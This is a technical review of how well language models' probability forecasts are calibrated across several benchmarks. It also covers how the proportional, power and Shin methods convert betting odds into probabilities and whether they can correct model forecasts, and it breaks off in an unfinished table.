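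Nel found the opposite error on KalshiBench. The questions resolved in October and November 2025, and the models saw the resolution criteria but no news. Claude Opus 4.5 looked overconfident at both ends. It gave 36 events probabilities below 10%, averaging 5.4%, and 19% of those events happened. It gave 20 events probabilities above 90%, averaging 94.6%, and 70% of those happened. The figures for GPT-5.2-XHigh look far worse. Its 104 numbers in the top bin averaged 95.9, and Nel's reliability data list an "accuracy" of 33.7% for them.

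That accuracy conflicts with another of Nel's tables, in which only 27.7% of GPT-5.2-XHigh's answers were wrong when it was more than 90% confident, so about 72% were right. The two figures can both be correct only if "accuracy" in the reliability data means the share of events that happened. The totals fit this reading. Multiplying each bin's "accuracy" by its number of forecasts and adding the results gives 121, the number of questions that resolved "yes", whereas the model answered 196 questions correctly.

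So about 35 of the 104 events happened, yet the model was right about most of the 104. This supports the earlier inference that many of its high numbers were its confidence that the answer was "no". Nel's published totals allow a similar check for all five models. If a model gave more numbers above 50 than "yes" answers, the difference is the minimum number of "no" answers that came with a number above 50.

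| Model | Numbers above 50 | "Yes" answers | "No" answers with a number above 50 (at least) | Answers wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 123 | 109 | 14 | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 180 | 72 | 108 | 32.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 222 | 81 | 141 | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 257 | 96 | 161 | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 299 | 69 | 230 | 27.7% |

Claude Opus 4.5 is the least affected. For the other four models, more than half of the numbers above 50 came with a "no" answer, so the upper half of their reliability data is weak evidence of how they judge likely events. Even Claude's result above 90% is uncertain, because only six of the 20 events in that range failed to happen, and Claude may have correctly answered "no" for some of those six.

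The problem affects the last column of the table less. Nel gives Claude's average confidence as 73.8%, which the reliability data reproduce only if a stated 5% counts as 95% confidence in "no". Under that rule, a model that answers "no" gets the same confidence score whether it writes 5 or 95. All five models still come out overconfident, since they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time when more than 90% confident. But the gap for GPT-5.2-XHigh shrinks from 62 percentage points to about 24. Over all questions, confidence exceeded accuracy by 16 points for Qwen3-235B, 15 for GPT-5.2-XHigh and less than 5 for Claude.

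Numbers below 10 are also less ambiguous, because a 4 given with the answer "no" can hardly be the model's confidence in that answer. Claude, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B made 36, 38 and 73 forecasts below 10, respectively. If these had been calibrated, about 2, 2 and 3 of the events would have happened, but 7, 10 and 26 did. The three models answered many of the same questions, so their results are not independent, but they are the strongest evidence in KalshiBench that models without news understate the probability of unlikely events.

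Models given news did better at low probabilities in Lu (2025), *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*. Lu tested 12 models on 464 questions from the second half of 2024, taken from the forecasting site Metaculus. For each question, each model received summaries of up to 30 news articles and made five forecasts. The models were fairly well calibrated below 10% but typically overconfident about events they thought likely. Events that Qwen3-32B considered nearly certain happened half the time. GPT-4.1's forecasts were close to the actual frequencies up to about 70%, but above that, events happened much less often than it forecast.

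The 464 questions are spread over the whole scale, leaving few forecasts in any narrow range, so "fairly well calibrated" is only a rough description. The questions may also have made low forecasts easy. Lu notes that the economics questions often split one figure into several ranges, such as inflation below 2%, between 2% and 3%, and above 3%. Only one range can be right, so a model needs little insight to predict that most of them will be wrong.

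Lu's models erred mainly by giving large probabilities that were too high, while their small probabilities were about right. Pooling the two groups, the shortcut described earlier, would therefore raise the small probabilities unnecessarily and not lower the large ones enough.

Lu tried a second prompt with the same articles. It asked for a scene, set on the day the question resolves, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the event. This change of format was enough to make two Claude Sonnet models hedge severely, giving about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time.

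Researchers have blamed both errors on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model toward responses that people rate highly. Alur and colleagues suspect that this training makes models cautious, while Nel suggests that it makes them overconfident because raters prefer confident answers. Both explanations are conjectures, but a user can correct a model's forecasts without knowing which is right.

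### Thresholds for fast-growing quantities

Many questions about extremes are about whether a quantity, such as a case count or a price, will pass some level. Forecast errors on these questions can change direction as the level rises.

Merrill and colleagues studied why more capable models set the upper end of their ranges too high when fast growth stops. They generated 50 artificial epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure reversed the growth. They gave the models 60 steps of the rise as unlabeled numbers and asked for forecasts up to 210 steps ahead. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62. When growth was linear before the same kind of drop, the correlation was +0.61, so a crash alone doesn't cause the problem. More capable models detect exponential growth more readily and extend it further, which makes their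 errors very large when the growth ends.

The models made this mistake even when they could identify the crisis behind the data. Given Brazilian price data from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation, but still forecast that the trend would continue. Its median forecast was about seven million times too high. When Merrill and colleagues asked models directly about the hyperinflations in their data, the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. Naming the country and start date removed the problem for COVID-19 cases but had no effect for hyperinflation.

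Lee and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Outcomes should exceed a model's 75th percentile at most a quarter of the time. They exceeded it 55.8% of the time in FreeCiv forecasts made 150 turns ahead, and 82.3% of the time in forecasts made 20 weeks ahead on records of American measles outbreaks from 1928 to 1962. All 28 models tested on measles set their 75th percentiles too low.

Merrill and colleagues used the same measles records as Lee and colleagues, but the two findings can both be true because the groups measured different things. Lee and colleagues counted how often the outcome was above the forecast, which gave each outbreak equal weight. Merrill and colleagues used a score measured in cases, so a few very large overestimates can outweigh many modest underestimates. They also compared models with one another. A capable model that raises its upper estimates will do better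 in severe seasons and much worse in mild ones, whatever the average model does.

A model's probabilities can therefore be too low for some levels of a series and too high for others. Its 75th percentile implies a 25% chance of a higher value, but for measles, higher values occurred over three times as often. A model that extends exponential growth may imply a 10% chance of exceeding a level far beyond anything plausible, when the true chance is close to zero. These probabilities come from percentiles, and a model might answer a direct yes-or-no question differently. But a correction that fits moderate thresholds could easily make forecasts for extreme ones worse.

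### Why the results differ

The results from the simulated cities and the market questions conflict partly because they group events differently. The Micropolis result covers events known to be rare, while the KalshiBench result covers events that a model called unlikely. A noisy forecaster can overstate the probability of events in the first group and understate it in the second, as the models did in FreeCiv.

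The information available to the models probably also matters. Suppose a model assigns 90% to every event it rates as likely. If it has access to news and those events happen 97% of the time, its forecasts are too cautious. If it has no news and they happen 70% of the time, the same forecasts are overconfident. This would fit the caution that Alur and colleagues found in a system with a good search tool and the overconfidence that Nel found in models without one. It fits Lu's results less well, since those models had news and were still overconfident at high probabilities. But they were older models and read summaries chosen for them, whereas the AIA agents could search again whenever something was missing.

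A system that searches well and averages several runs will probably be underconfident, while a single model without current information will probably be overconfident. Either expectation could be wrong for a particular model and prompt, and correcting in the wrong direction makes the forecasts worse. Users should therefore check the direction of the error on resolved questions before correcting anything, separately for small and large probabilities.

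| Study and system | Access to search | Questions | Grouping | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, Micropolis, 24 models | None; report on the city | Rare events in simulated cities | True chance | Small probabilities too large |
| Lee and colleagues, FreeCiv, 24 models | None; report on the game | Rare and near-certain events in a strategy game | True chance | Small probabilities too large, large ones too small |
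| Alur and colleagues, AIA Forecaster | Agents search the news | Real events, many from prediction markets | None; examples and gains from correction | Hedging |
| Nel, Claude Opus 4.5 | None | Kalshi markets | Stated probability | Overconfidence at both ends, less certain at the top |
| Nel, four other models | None | Kalshi markets | Confidence in the answer given | Overconfidence |
| Lu, 12 models, direct prompt | News summaries supplied | Metaculus tournaments | Stated probability | About right below 10%, overconfidence at the high end |
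| Lu, two Claude Sonnet models, story prompt | News summaries supplied | Metaculus tournaments | Stated probability | Severe hedging |
| Merrill and colleagues, up to 30 models | None; past values of the series | Quantities that grow fast and may collapse | None; ranges scored against outcomes | Upper end too high, more so in capable models |

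## How the proportional, Shin and power methods convert betting odds

The proportional, power and Shin methods need only the odds for a single event, which are often all that betting researchers have before the result is known. In contrast, finding the direction of a language model's errors takes hundreds of forecasts and their outcomes. Each betting method relies on an assumption about how the bookmaker spread the margin over the outcomes, and the choice of method matters most for unlikely outcomes.

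In an example race with five horses at decimal odds of 1.67, 3.33, 6.67, 10 and 20, the quoted probabilities are 60%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%. The booksum is therefore 1.20, and each method has to remove 20 percentage points. *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* (Egidi, Pauli and Torelli, 2018) puts the usual margin at 5–10%, but a larger one makes the differences between the methods easier to see. In the formulas below, *q* is a quoted probability, *p* is the probability a method derives from it and *B* is the booksum.

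### The proportional and power methods

The proportional method divides every quote by the booksum:

*p* = *q*/*B*

The 5% horse's probability becomes 5%/1.20, or about 4.2%. This is correct if every horse carries the same margin, so that a bet on any of them loses 16.7% of the stake on average. The ratios between the quotes don't change, so the favorite remains twelve times as likely to win as the outsider. If the odds overstate longshots' chances relative to favorites', the converted probabilities will too.

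The power method raises every quote to the same exponent:

*p* = *q*^*k*, with *k* chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1

No simple formula gives *k*, but the sum falls steadily as *k* rises, so a computer can find *k* by trial. For the five horses, the sum is 1.20 at *k* = 1, 1.08 at 1.1 and 0.97 at 1.2, and it reaches 1 at about 1.171. The favorite's probability is then 92% of its quote, while the 5% horse's is only 60% of its quote, or 3.0%. The method assumes that the logarithm of the true probability is a fixed multiple of the logarithm of the quote, but unlike Shin's method, it isn't based on a theory of the bookmaker.

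Clarke, Kovalchik and Ingram set out the power method for betting odds in *Adjusting Bookmaker's Odds to Allow for Overround* (2017). Unlike the even simpler method of subtracting the same amount from every quote, it can't produce a negative probability. An R Project guide to odds conversion repeats an example from Clarke and colleagues with quotes of 87%, 20%, 10%, 5%, 2% and 1%. Equal subtraction turns the last two into −2.2% and −3.2%, while the power method gives 0.46% and 0.18%.

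### Shin's bookmaker

In papers from the early 1990s, the economist Hyun Song Shin argued that bookmakers offer poor odds on longshots to protect themselves against bettors who know the result. *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting* (Whelan, 2024) goes through the model step by step.

In Shin's model, everyone bets the same amount. A share *z* of the bettors are insiders who know which horse will win. Each of the others is certain that a particular horse will win, and the share of them who back a given horse equals its true probability *p*. When that horse wins, the bookmaker pays all the insiders and a fraction *p* of the others. At odds of 1/*q*, the payout is therefore [*z* + (1−*z*)*p*]/*q*. The horse wins with probability *p*, so it adds [*zp* + (1−*z*)*p*²]/*q* to the expected payout.

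The bookmaker knows the true probabilities and picks the quotes that make the total expected payout as small as possible. Without some limit, every quote would go up to 100%, so the model puts a cap on the booksum. The best quotes under that cap are proportional to the square root of *zp* + (1−*z*)*p*². Shin then assumes that competition leaves the bookmaker with no profit, so that payouts equal stakes on average. This fixes the scale:

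*q*²/*B* = *zp* + (1−*z*)*p*²

Solving this quadratic equation for *p* gives the formula that betting researchers use:

*p* = [√(*z*² + 4(1−*z*)*q*²/*B*) − *z*] / [2(1−*z*)]

The insider share is unknown, but only one value makes the probabilities sum to 1. With *n* outcomes, and *n* greater than 2, that condition can be rearranged to

*z* = [Σ√(*z*² + 4(1−*z*)*q*²/*B*) − 2] / (*n* − 2)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. One starts with *z* = 0 on the right-hand side, gets a new *z* on the left, puts that back in on the right and repeats. For the five horses, the first two rounds give 0.0636 and 0.0550, and the value settles at about 0.0545. So the model attributes about 5.5% of the money to insiders.

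| Quoted probability | Proportional | Power (*k* = 1.171) | Shin (*z* = 0.0545) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50.0% | 55.0% | 53.5% |
| 30% | 25.0% | 24.4% | 25.4% |
| 15% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 11.5% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| 5% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 2.6% |

The methods' estimates differ by more percentage points for the favorite than for the outsider, but the relative difference is larger for the outsider. The highest estimate for the outsider is 1.6 times the lowest, compared with 1.1 times for the favorite. Fair decimal odds on the outsider would be 24 by the proportional method, 33 by the power method and 38 by Shin's.

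Shin's method cuts the outsider's probability so heavily because insiders are most dangerous to the bookmaker when the outsider wins. They then hold about 69% of the winning stakes, since hardly anyone else backed the outsider, compared with about 10% when the favorite wins. The bookmaker therefore shortens the odds on the outsider much more than on the favorite, and the method reverses this adjustment.

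The methods differ more as the quotes get smaller. For a horse whose true chance is well below *z*, the term *zp* is much larger than (1−*z*)*p*², so the quote is roughly proportional to the square root of the probability. Halving a small quote therefore divides Shin's probability by about four, the power method's by 2.25 (with the exponent of 1.171) and the proportional method's by two. In the six-outcome example from Clarke and colleagues, the quote of 1% becomes 0.8% with the proportional method, 0.18% with the power method and 0.10% with Shin's.

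### Two outcomes

With two outcomes, Shin's method does something much simpler. Write the equation *q*²/*B* = *zp* + (1−*z*)*p*² once for each outcome and subtract one from the other. Because *B* is the sum of the two quotes and the two probabilities sum to 1, nearly everything cancels, leaving

*p*₁ − *p*₂ = *q*₁ − *q*₂

The difference between the probabilities equals the difference between the quotes, so each quote must fall by half the excess, giving *p* = *q* − (*B*−1)/2. This formula does not contain the insider share, so subtracting equal amounts from the two quotes gives the same result without any assumption about insiders.

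Berkowitz, Depken and Gandar (2016), in *The Conversion of Money Lines into Win Probabilities*, found this result while comparing seven methods of converting American two-way odds, including Shin's. The seven methods gave only three different sets of probabilities. One method, published by Rascher in 1999, averaged two win probabilities for the favorite, the one at which a bet on it would break even and the one at which a bet against it would. Using algebra software, Berkowitz and colleagues found to their complete surprise that this average always equals Shin's probability.

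On a prediction market, Rascher's average is the midpoint between the buying and selling prices. In the Kalshi inflation market described earlier, "Yes" cost 32 cents and "No" 72 cents. Buying "No" at 72 cents is the same as selling "Yes" at 28, so the midpoint is 30 cents, or a probability of 30%. Shin's method also gives 30%, while the proportional method gives 30.8% and the power method 29.6%.

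The methods differ more when the match is one-sided. One of the money lines that Berkowitz and colleagues use pays $100 on a $1,150 bet on the favorite and $890 on a $100 bet on the underdog. The quotes are 92.0% and 10.1%, which add up to 2.1 points more than 100%. The proportional method gives the underdog a 9.9% chance, Shin's method 9.1% and the power method 8.6%. The power method makes the largest cut here, whereas Shin's did for the five horses. Which of the two cuts more depends on how many outcomes there are and how the quotes are spread over them.

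### Margin and bias

The power and Shin methods both infer the size of the favorite-longshot bias from the size of the margin. The main question about these methods is whether that inference is sound, and Whelan gives good reasons to doubt it.

The weak point of Shin's method is its assumption that the bookmaker makes zero profit. Flutter, the owner of the bookmaker Paddy Power, reported keeping 10.7% of the money staked with its British and Irish sportsbook business in 2022 and 11.8% in 2023. If Shin's bookmaker faced no insiders (*z* = 0) but had to earn a margin like this, its best quotes would be exactly proportional to the true probabilities, and the proportional method would be right. But under the zero-profit assumption, any excess of the booksum over 1 has to come from insiders. For an evenly matched contest with a booksum of 1.05 and no insiders, Shin's method therefore gives an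 insider share of 5%.

The five horses could be a case of this. If their true chances are 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 8.3% and 4.2%, and the bookmaker raises each by a fifth, the result is the quotes in the example. Shin's method would then estimate an insider share of 5.5% when there are no insiders, and lower the last horse's probability from the correct 4.2% to 2.6%.

Whelan calculated *z* for 84,230 European football matches and for professional tennis matches between 2011 and 2022. Its correlation with the booksum was 0.99 in football and 0.97 in tennis. The formula should produce such a close relationship because, when the margin is small and no outcome is very unlikely, *z* is approximately the booksum's excess over 1 divided by one less than the number of outcomes. For the average booksums of 1.069 in football, with three outcomes, and 1.058 in tennis, with two, this approximation gives 0.035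 and 0.058. Whelan's averages for *z* are 0.035 and 0.059. Both *z* and the margin were nearly twice as high in Scotland's fourth tier as in the English Premier League. Lower research costs per dollar staked and stronger competition for popular matches would explain that difference as well as insiders do.

Shin's probabilities may still be right, because a method can work for reasons its inventor didn't have in mind. Whelan also describes a bookmaker with market power whose customers are right on average but disagree about each team's chances. More disagreement lets the bookmaker charge a higher margin and makes the odds on the longshot worse relative to those on the favorite, so the margin carries information about the bias. But in the same model, a higher cost of handling each bet raises the margin without changing the ratio between the two odds. Someone who has only the booksum can't tell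 which of the two raised the margin.

Actual markets differ in the same way. Hegarty and Whelan (2025), in *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds*, compared ordinary football odds with Asian handicap odds, where the bookmaker gives the weaker team a head start. The ordinary odds had a favorite-longshot bias, but the handicap odds had none, even for the same matches at the same bookmakers. Berkowitz and colleagues found a similar contrast between American sports. In baseball games from 1978 to 1989, the proportional method's probabilities already agreed closely with the results. In more recent college basketball, its probabilities were clearly too high for underdogs, and Shin's method reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

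### Tests on football odds

Shin's method did best in the early comparisons. Egidi and colleagues report that a 2014 study by Štrumbelj found it the best overall, ahead of both the proportional method and regressions fitted to past odds and results. The study used the ranked probability score, which is related to the Brier score and suits outcomes with a natural order. If the home team wins, a forecaster who expected a draw is penalized less than one who expected an away win. Berkowitz and colleagues list three other studies in which Shin's method beat the proportional method.

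Sports economists use probabilities derived from betting odds to measure how uncertain a match is and to test whether uncertainty draws larger crowds. *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds* (Štrumbelj, 2016) found that the proportional method gave biased probabilities, and that switching methods changed the probabilities enough to produce contradictory conclusions.

*Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Goto, Takeishi and Yairi, 2026) is by far the largest test among these studies, covering 90,014 football matches from 2012 to 2024 and the odds of five bookmakers. The table gives the average log score in nats, where lower is better. The "Shin variant" calculates a separate insider share for each outcome and then rescales the results. The last column shows the paper's new method, which subtracts an amount proportional to √(1−*q*) from each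 quote.

| Bookmaker | Proportional | Shin | Shin variant | Power | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet365 | 1.00372 | 1.00336 | 1.00362 | 1.00334 | 1.00341 |
| Bet&Win | 1.00417 | 1.00356 | 1.00368 | 1.00350 | 1.00349 |
| Interwetten | 1.00575 | 1.00477 | 1.00479 | 1.00455 | 1.00449 |
| Pinnacle | 1.00449 | 1.00432 | 1.00430 | 1.00431 | 1.00428 |
| William Hill | 1.00425 | 1.00360 | 1.00404 | 1.00349 | 1.00359 |

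The proportional method had the worst score at all five bookmakers. The power method scored better than the standard Shin method at all five, but by no more than 0.00022. The new method had the best score at three bookmakers but scored worse than the power method at Bet365 and William Hill.

These differences are tiny. A forecaster who gave each of the three results a one-third chance would score 1.0986, and even the proportional method improves on that by about 0.095. The power method improves on it by only a further 0.0002 to 0.0012. With so many matches, a difference can be statistically significant even if it is too small to matter in practice for the average forecast.

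The average scores are also poor evidence about longshots, because few football results are real longshots. The new method scores almost the same as the others in football, yet it can treat longshots very differently. In the five-horse race, it would take 2.9 percentage points off the favorite and 4.5 off the outsider, leaving the outsider with a chance of 0.5%, about a fifth of Shin's figure and an eighth of the proportional one. The new method fails when the subtraction would reduce a quote to zero or less, which in a three-way bet with a 5% margin happens to quotes below about 2%. Goto and colleagues had to fall back on the proportional method in fewer than one match in a thousand, so their data can hold very few quotes that small.

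Goto and colleagues also tested Shin's assumption about insiders. They reasoned that a low booksum would mean few insiders and therefore less accurate odds. Across combinations of bookmaker and season, they found no significant correlation between the booksum and the log score. This is a weak test because the bookmaker in Shin's model already knows the true probabilities and sets the odds before anyone bets, so insiders don't make the odds more informative. Whelan's objection is more serious because it applies even if the rest of the model is correct.

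The methods that correct for the favorite-longshot bias fail more clearly on draws. When Goto and colleagues added up the draw probabilities from each method, these methods all tended to predict too few draws, while the proportional total did not differ significantly from the actual number at any bookmaker. The shortfall was significant for all of them at Bet365, and for the power method but not standard Shin at Bet&Win and Interwetten. Egidi and colleagues had seen the same tendency in ten seasons of Spanish football, where Shin's draw probabilities were mostly lower than the proportional ones.

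Draws are usually less likely than a win for the stronger team, so the power and Shin methods treat them as longshots and lower their probabilities. Goto and colleagues suspect that bettors overrate draws less than they overrate weak teams. If so, a formula that uses only the quoted odds cannot account for this difference, and it can improve the average score while making forecasts of draws worse.

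### Exponents fitted to results

Goto and colleagues also tried a regression that does use past results. It raises every quote to an exponent β and then divides by the sum:

*p* = *q*^β / Σ*q*^β

The formula has an exponent, like the power method, and a division, like the proportional method, and with β = 1 it is the proportional method. The power method uses the exponent that makes one event's quotes sum to 1, whereas the regression uses the one that gives the best log score over thousands of finished matches. The division then makes the regression's probabilities sum to 1. If longshots had won as often as the proportional method implied, β would be near 1 however large the margin was.

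The fitted exponents were above 1 for all five bookmakers, which confirms the favorite-longshot bias from results alone. Goto and colleagues also report the average of Σ*q*^β before the division. This average was below 1 for every bookmaker, so the fitted exponents were generally larger than those the power method would have chosen. In a typical football match, adding 0.01 to the exponent lowers the sum by about 0.01, so the reported averages can be used to estimate the power method's exponents roughly.

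| Bookmaker | Exponent fitted to results | Average sum before division | Power method's exponent (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet365 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| Bet&Win | 1.12 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Interwetten | 1.15 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Pinnacle | 1.06 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| William Hill | 1.12 | 0.96 | 1.08 |

The two columns of exponents rise and fall together, so the margin gave some indication of the bias among these bookmakers. The bias it implied was too low in every case.

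For the five horses, an exponent of 1.06 would put the outsider at 3.7%, and an exponent of 1.15 would put it at 3.1%. Suppose the bookmaker removes the whole margin and quotes 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 8.3% and 4.2%. The fitted exponents still give 3.7% and 3.1%, because the regression rescales the result, so dividing every quote by 1.2 makes no difference. The power and Shin methods now leave the outsider at 4.2%, because the booksum is 1 and there is no margin to remove. They will leave any quotes or model forecasts that already sum to 1 unchanged, however biased those numbers are.

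Fitting to results is not automatically better. The regressions in Štrumbelj's 2014 comparison lost to Shin, and Goto and colleagues found that their single exponent beat two standard regressions with more parameters at all five bookmakers. It inherited the problem with draws, however, and predicted significantly too few of them at four of the five. (Its log scores are hard to compare with those of the methods that use only the odds. At Bet365 it scored 1.00375, slightly worse than the proportional method, although the proportional method is one of the options the regression could have chosen. The two sets of scores probably come from different matches.)

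A fitted exponent is also specific to the data used to fit it. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) fitted the two-outcome version of the same formula to 23 million trades on Kalshi contracts for American basketball, baseball and ice hockey games, separately for different times before the end of the game. The exponent was close to 1 between four hours and half an hour before the end, but rose to between 1.27 and 1.31 in all three leagues in the last ten minutes. The prices of the two teams' contracts sum to 1 apart from the gap between buying and selling prices, so the booksum hardly reflects this change, and the power and Shin methods would have made almost no correction at any time.

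Moshrefi's figure for the last ten minutes is only a rough guide. A second fit, identical except that the curve could also shift sideways, gave slopes of 1.62 for basketball, 2.05 for baseball and 4.56 for ice hockey. At an exponent of 1.3, a contract priced at 20 cents would win about 14% of the time, but in ice hockey, contracts at 10 to 40 cents in the final ten minutes hardly ever won. The observed curve there looked more like a step than like any curve a single exponent can produce.

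## Applying the betting-odds methods to model forecasts

If a model gives a bill a 5% chance of passing, the implied chance that it fails is 95%. These probabilities sum to 1, so there is no margin for the betting-odds methods to remove. All three methods return 5%, even if such bills actually pass 1% or 20% of the time.

The proof takes two lines. For a stated probability *p*, the quotes are *p* and 1−*p*, and the booksum is 1.

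- Proportional and Shin: *p*/1 = *p*, and *p* − (1−1)/2 = *p*.
- Power: *p*^*k* + (1−*p*)^*k* equals 1 at *k* = 1 and falls as *k* rises, so *k* must be 1.

A user could add a margin by hand, but the result would then depend on the margin chosen, and the forecast provides no basis for choosing one. Raising both quotes by 2% and applying Shin's method turns the 5% into 4.1%, while raising them by 5% turns it into 2.75%.

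Asking about all the outcomes in one prompt may leave nothing to correct. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about 14 overlapping ranges for a stock's next daily return. They measured incoherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading at the model's probabilities. If the forecasts are made coherent while keeping the largest change to any one of them as small as possible, that change equals the profit. With one question per prompt, the profit averaged 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. When GPT-OSS-120B got all 14 questions in one prompt, almost no incoherence remained beyond rounding error.

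The betting methods can therefore change a model's forecasts only if its probabilities don't already sum to 1, which mostly happens when the user asks about each outcome separately.

### Correcting answers to separate questions

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on separate questions about real events. It uses 1,587 test questions that ForecastBench released between May and July 2026. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the opposite question, a chain of broader and narrower events and, where it could, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. GPT-5.1 then searched the news and forecast each question separately.

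Its answers often contradicted each other. The mean squared deviation of the sum of its probabilities from 1 was 0.047 for pairs of opposites and 0.224 for sets of three or more alternatives. The typical deviations (the square roots) were about 0.22 and 0.47, several times the bookmaker's margin on an ordinary football match.

With two outcomes, Shin's method subtracts half the excess from each quote. If a model answers *q*₁ for "yes" and *q*₂ for "no", the corrected probability of "yes" is *q*₁ − (*q*₁+*q*₂−1)/2. This equals [*q*₁ + (1−*q*₂)]/2, the average of the model's two estimates of "yes". For example, if a model gives a bill a 5% chance of passing and, in another session, a 90% chance of failing, its two estimates of passing are 5% and 10%, and Shin's method returns 7.5%. The corrected pair is also the projection of the original pair, meaning the coherent pair with the smallest total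 squared change. Averaging two noisy estimates is sensible if they are about equally good.

Yuan and colleagues tested projection on whole groups of related questions, and it improved the Brier score by 2.8%. They compared it with several alternatives, including a small language model trained to revise each forecast after reading all the related questions, forecasts and reasoning. The table gives the change in the Brier score and in the squared deviation from 1, pooled over pairs and larger sets.

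| Treatment of GPT-5.1's forecasts | Change in Brier score | Change in squared deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts coherent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs of each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% |
| Reconciler without the forecaster's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Reconciler with ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
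| Reconciler not trained for coherence | −9.7% | −52% |

Coherence by itself did little for accuracy. GPT-5.1's forecasts got worse when it made them perfectly coherent, and the reconciler did about as well without training for coherence as with it. The reconciler's improvement depended on the reasoning it was given. With only the questions and the numbers, it improved forecasts about as much as projection did. A betting method uses even less information, since it ignores the wording of the questions.

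The 2.8% improvement may also come more from using extra forecasts than from removing any bias. The groups contained about seven questions on average, so projection used about seven forecasts. Averaging ten runs of the original question helped more than twice as much. The forecasts for the opposite questions were also less accurate than those for the originals, with a Brier score of 0.176 against 0.152, so an equal average probably gives the opposite questions too much weight.

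No published study appears to have applied the Shin or power method to a language model's forecasts. The nearest example, *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), uses this kind of conversion in the ordinary way, to remove the margin from bookmakers' odds before comparing them with seven models' forecasts for 104 football matches.

Projection isn't a good substitute for the betting methods when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose a model gives five candidates 60%, 50%, 10%, 5% and 3%. Projecting this set alone subtracts the same amount from each of the first three and cuts the last two to zero, giving 53.3%, 43.3%, 3.3%, 0% and 0%. The change in the last two would barely affect the Brier score, but the log score would be infinite if either candidate won.

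### Whether the sums exceed 1

A squared deviation is the same for a sum of 0.8 as for a sum of 1.2, so the figures of 0.047 and 0.224 don't reveal whether GPT-5.1's sums resemble a bookmaker's. Yuan and colleagues don't report the average sums, but one of their tests makes it possible to work them out. The test multiplied every forecast by the same factor, *c* = 0.9506, and the squared deviation fell from 0.0468 to 0.0421 for pairs and from 0.2237 to 0.1787 for larger sets. If *D* is the squared deviation before and *D*′ the squared deviation after, the average sum is

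[1 − *D*′ − *c*²(1−*D*)] / [2*c*(1−*c*)]

This gives about 1.03 for pairs and 1.28 for larger sets. The pairs scatter widely on both sides of 1. The average excess over 1 accounts for only about 2% of the squared deviation for pairs, but about a third for larger sets. Averaging ten runs removed 76% of the squared deviation for pairs but only 21% for larger sets, so random variation between runs caused most of the disagreement within pairs but not most of the error in larger sets.

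Two other studies give signed figures. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. They asked for the probability that each of three possible labels was correct for each of 160 texts. This was classification, not forecasting, but exactly one label applied to each text, so the three probabilities should sum to 1. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, of failure in 60 short scenarios, such as a student taking an exam.

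| Study and system | Outcomes | Average sum |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.1 with search | 2 | 1.03 |
| Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.1 with search | 3 or more | 1.28 |
| Li and colleagues, Jev | 3 | 1.14 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability | 3 | 1.03 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B, probability of "yes" as the next word | 3 | 0.71 |
| Cho and Koshiyama, 14 models | 2 | 1.04 to 1.17 |
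| Cho and Koshiyama, Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Cho and Koshiyama, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0.92 |

Sums above 1 are more common, but the exceptions matter. The two rows for Qwen's labels come from the same model and the same texts. A user who read the probabilities off the next word would conclude that they were far too low, and one who asked the model to write them down would find them slightly too high. (The stated sum of 1.03 is three times the average for a single label.)

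The sum of a model's probabilities for success and failure is better read as a booksum than as a sign of optimism, which is how Cho and Koshiyama interpret sums above 1. A model that overrated success by ten points and underrated failure by ten would be optimistic, yet its probabilities would still sum to 1. GPT-5.4-mini's sums were high because it put both success and failure above 50% on average. The sum also varies between questions for the same model. GPT-5.4's sums averaged 1.10, but it gave the student taking the exam a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, a sum of 0.92.

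A sum other than 1 may also come from badly chosen outcomes. The probabilities should sum to less than 1 if the list leaves out a possible winner, and to more than 1 if two entries overlap. Claude proposed sets of alternatives for 404 of the 1,587 questions, and a second check by a language model rejected 35 of these sets. Users should look for such mistakes in the list before correcting the probabilities.

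Large deviations are still useful as warnings. *Latent Coherence* (2026), a test of seven frontier models, found that when a model was persistently incoherent on an item, its estimate tended to be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar found that more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across their 15 models. When a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to much more or less than 100%, running the question again or reading the model's reasoning is likely to help more than any formula.

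### Sums below 1

Cho and Koshiyama open with the example of a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, so the booksum is 0.85. Bookmakers don't normally offer odds with a booksum below 1, because anyone could back both outcomes for a sure profit, but the formulas still return an answer.

| Method | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 70% | 15% |
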